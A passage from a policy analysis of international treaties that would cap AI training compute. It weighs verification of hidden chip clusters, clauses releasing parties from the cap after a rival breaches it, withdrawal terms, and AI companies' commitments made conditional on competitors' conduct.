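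Checking declared data centres is easier than finding hidden chips. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to develop and install the equipment. If inspectors also track every new chip from the factory, they only have to find the chips that governments hid before the treaty began. But a government that expects a treaty has time to hide some. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the Scher agreement, worried that the United States and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side".

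### A run can be over before anyone complains

Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on how high the cap is. The caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 calculations, in the Scher agreement, to 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to reach three of these caps at full speed. Actual training would probably take two or three times as long.

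| Chips in the hidden cluster | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

With a training cap of 10^24 operations, a cluster too small for satellites to single out could exceed the limit in under two weeks. With a cap of 10^27, even 100,000 hidden chips would need four months, which would give investigators some chance of finding them first. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, but a low cap is the easiest to break in secret.

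These times matter less if the breach is small. A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 calculations would be weaker than many that companies have already released. The danger comes from a project that goes far beyond the cap, and going that far takes more time or more chips.

### Writing the release clause

A finished training run is therefore a poor trigger for release, because it may last only days and leave behind only files. A building full of undeclared chips is much better evidence because inspectors can visit it and count the chips. The clause could apply when inspectors find an undeclared cluster above a stated size, say 10,000 chips, whatever its owner uses it for. A prohibited run in a declared data centre could be a separate ground for release. It would be easier to prove because monitoring equipment would already be in the building.

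The clause should also deny release to a state that has an undeclared cluster of its own. Otherwise, if Scher is right that both powers may hide some chips, each could expose the other's cluster and claim to be the injured party.

Article XI of the Scher agreement gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council approves an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The council can then find a violation and respond by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up hardware, or calling for sanctions. But each power has a veto on the council, which would apparently let it block a finding against itself.

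Article XII avoids that veto by letting a party act on its own judgment. A party with "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build superintelligence may take measures as drastic as sabotage or an air strike, which the council reviews afterwards. Neither article lets a party exceed the cap because another has done so.

A release clause could let the treaty's technical staff determine the facts, with no vote for the accuser or the accused. The United States and China would then lose the veto that makes the agreement acceptable to them. They might accept this for a narrow physical question, such as how many chips a building contains, but probably not for a judgement about another government's intentions.

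The standard of proof has to be high because secret clusters are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts and one secret one. A test that detects the secret site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about ten innocent sites, so a flagged site has only an 8 per cent chance of being the secret one. If a separate test with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to 89 per cent. For small clusters, there are perhaps 20,000 ordinary sites to search, and a site flagged by both tests has only a 29 per cent chance of being the secret one.

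The error rates here are invented, but a government that acted on one satellite image or one informer would usually be wrong, even if its methods were good. The clause should require at least two independent kinds of evidence and an inspection. If the accused state refused to admit inspectors, the treaty could impose immediate penalties, but it should not treat the refusal as proof, which is how Britain treated Japan's silence about its battleships in 1938.

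The drafters must also decide how far to release the other parties. Like a membership condition on training, the release can't work pair by pair, but it doesn't have to cover every party. It could cover only the other leading power, since most of the forty states have no developer near the cap. It could also be limited to a stated number of calculations.

A suspended cap can be restored for future training, but inspectors who watch a state erase a model it trained during the suspension can't be sure that no copy remains. The effects of a six-month suspension therefore last much longer than six months.

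### One suspected run and three responses

Suppose the treaty's cap is 10^25. American officials identify an undeclared site in China that seems to hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents and has been drawing between 30 and 40 megawatts for ten weeks. If its owner has been training one model at 40 per cent of full speed, the run has reached about 7 × 10^25 calculations, seven times the cap. China replies that the site forecasts the weather. (The same problem would arise if the site were in Nevada and the complaint came from Beijing.)

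Under an automatic full release, American limits end the day the United States decides that China has broken the cap. American developers can begin a much larger run almost immediately, because their chips are already in working data centres. China then sees an American run above the cap and claims a release too. The United States has responded quickly if the Chinese site really was a training cluster, and its larger supply of chips gives it a good chance of staying ahead. But if the site was forecasting the weather, the United States has broken the cap first and started the race.

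A matched, temporary release begins with an inspection. If inspectors confirm that the cluster exists, the United States may train one model with up to 7 × 10^25 calculations, in a monitored facility and within six months. The cap otherwise stays in force. This arrangement resembles the escalator clauses of the naval treaties and would probably prevent a false alarm from starting a race.

Matching is harder for training runs than for destroyers, because nobody can measure a secret run precisely. If the site held 20,000 to 40,000 chips running at 30 to 50 per cent of full speed, the run used about 4 × 10^25 to 12 × 10^25 calculations. The United States would want to match the highest estimate, and China would insist on the lowest. The Chinese model might also be better or worse than others trained with the same amount of computing, depending on its data and methods.

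A matched release also lets a government that wants a higher cap get one by breaking the existing cap and letting its rival catch up. Both powers end up with a model seven times over the limit, and neither has made AI any safer.

If the treaty allows no release, the cap still binds the United States, and the other parties can respond only by acting against China. They can demand that it shut down the site, surrender the chips and admit more inspectors. They could also escalate to sanctions and finally to force, as the Scher agreement allows. China might still keep a copy of the model. According to the estimate of past progress that Scher and colleagues use, seven times as much computing improves a model about as much as twenty-one months of advances in training methods. That advantage would be considerable but not necessarily decisive.

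| Response | If the suspicion is right | If the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic full release | Both powers race without limits | The United States breaks the cap first |
| Matched, temporary release | Both powers have a model about seven times over the cap | The inspection should prevent a release |
| No release | China loses chips but may keep the model | The inspection clears China |

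Automatic release is the worst choice because uncertain evidence of a breach would be enough to start a race. Refusing any release is the safest response to a first breach, as long as China lets the other parties close the site. If China refuses and continues training, a president would find it very hard to keep American developers under the cap. A matched release would then be better than an American withdrawal because inspectors would stay in both countries.

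### Whether the threat of release would deter cheating

Supporters of a conduct condition argue that a state has less reason to cheat if its rival can respond. This fits models of repeated promises, in which restraint lasts if the response comes soon enough. Supporters also argue that governments won't sign without a way to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than on most subjects, so they will prefer an agreement they can leave. An agreement that restricts them too tightly may also make violations more likely. An ordinary right to withdraw might satisfy this demand, but a release limited in size would damage the treaty less.

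Critics reply that a state that answered a violation by exceeding the limits itself would also be harming itself. Scher contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its opponents, with a superintelligence that nobody controls, which would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. If American leaders believe this, they would see responding to a secret Chinese project with an American one as doubling the number of dangerous projects. China may also guess that they would hesitate to respond this way, which would undermine the threat, as it does the threat to resume racing in Gan's model.

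A release may also come too late to help the United States much, if the secret project gives China a lasting lead. How likely that is depends on what the treaty lets everyone else do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, *AI 2040* argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with projects run openly, because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments can declare.

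One per cent of today's 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, twice as many as in the underwater cluster that Teague and colleagues considered. The argument in *AI 2040* works because the open projects keep advancing while the secret one tries to catch up. Under a strict cap, the open projects stop advancing, and even a slow secret project eventually overtakes them. The Scher agreement therefore needs better detection than a treaty that only slows development, and the threat of release compensates more for poor detection when the open projects are still advancing.

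To use its release, a state would also need working equipment and trained people, like a government that kept gas for retaliation. Scher and colleagues would leave AI chips in place so that people could go on using existing AI. They acknowledge the danger that a country that decided to ignore the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Because the chips would remain, most of the equipment for a race would exist with or without a release clause.

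To enforce the Scher agreement's limits on research, inspectors would track where the relevant researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 of them at top AI companies. After several years, many would have moved to other fields, so a government that relied on a release clause would have to keep teams in practice. That practice would be hard to distinguish from the research that the agreement forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions and four purposes for them, including finding secret projects. Scher thinks checking would become much harder once AI systems do most of the research, because inspectors could no longer concentrate on a few thousand people.

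### Leaving the agreement

The Scher agreement does not let an injured party match a violation, but it does allow withdrawal. Article XV lets a state leave because of extraordinary events, the same ground used in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and adds new conditions.

A state leaving the agreement must give twelve months' notice and use that time to help the other parties ensure it can't build dangerous AI afterwards. It must move its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the executive council approves, or permanently disable them. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the other parties may still use force against it.

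This would prevent a withdrawal from starting a race, but it would be harsh on a state that had kept the rules. If the United States left because China had cheated, it would have to give up its chips while China kept a secret cluster. The United States would do better to stay, which is presumably what Scher and colleagues want. They concede that raising barriers to withdrawal is hard in practice. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody could force the United States or China to ship its chips abroad.

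Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's declared data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Another option is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them. With switches, the United States could respond to a Chinese violation by shutting down Chinese chips, so it would not need to release its own developers from the cap. But a secret cluster would have no switch, and either government might be tempted to use the switches in an unrelated dispute.

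Finke asks how an agreement should end if it succeeds. A survey of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. They mostly provided for states that wanted to leave early. Finke therefore compares seven ways to decide when a cap should rise or end, including a fixed date, an absence of AI accidents, and progress in making AI safe.

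Finke considers accuracy the most important test, meaning the limit should rise only when the risks have fallen. By that standard, a rival's breach is a bad reason to raise the limit, because it is not evidence that AI has become safer. Finke ranks preserving each state's freedom to decide second, and a release clause does better on that test.

The recommended agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for lifting the cap. These conditions must address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race.

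| | Scher agreement, Article XV | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, then new conditions, a two-year extension or an end |
| Ground for withdrawal | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Twelve months | Four months |
| What a departing state does with its chips | Gives them up or disables them | No special rule |

Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country that never signed got enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data centre for them, the parties would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. If every country able to build frontier AI had signed, Finke would not include a right to withdraw, because states have used such rights in controversial ways.

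A party could presumably also cite another party's cheating as an extraordinary event, but the notice period suits that case less well. In the example, China had been training for ten weeks when the United States noticed. With four months' notice, American developers could resume a little more than six months after the secret run began, which would use up most of the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes. Under Article XV they could not resume until more than fourteen months after the run began, and by then they would have no chips.

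### What companies promise about their competitors

AI companies have made some of their commitments conditional on one another's conduct. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to dangerous models. The company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its own safeguards would stay more protective than the other developer's.

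OpenAI reasons that its precautions achieve less if an equally dangerous system is already available elsewhere. That is sometimes true. For example, if anyone can get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, another company's refusal to provide them protects fewer people. The argument is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds its own danger.

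OpenAI's clause avoids the hardest problem for a treaty, searching for hidden chips, because competitors release their products in public. It also limits the response more carefully than the French gas reservation did. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and the clause doesn't specify when the original requirements return. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful company's safeguards would set the minimum for all of them, though the others would remain slightly more careful.

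Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released something, whereas Anthropic's change rests on what it expects competitors to do. Russia similarly ended its missile moratorium over American deployments that had not yet happened.

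Anthropic's argument is plausible, because one company's pause would not have stopped the others. But competitors are most likely to press ahead when models are advancing fastest, which is also when a pause would be most useful. A promise that lapses if competitors press ahead therefore offers little protection when it is most needed.

Finke encourages AI companies to develop their existing conditions for releasing a model into criteria that governments could use to decide when to lift an international cap. Companies' safety tests might serve that purpose, but clauses about competitors could not, because they let a company weaken its safeguards even if its model is no safer.
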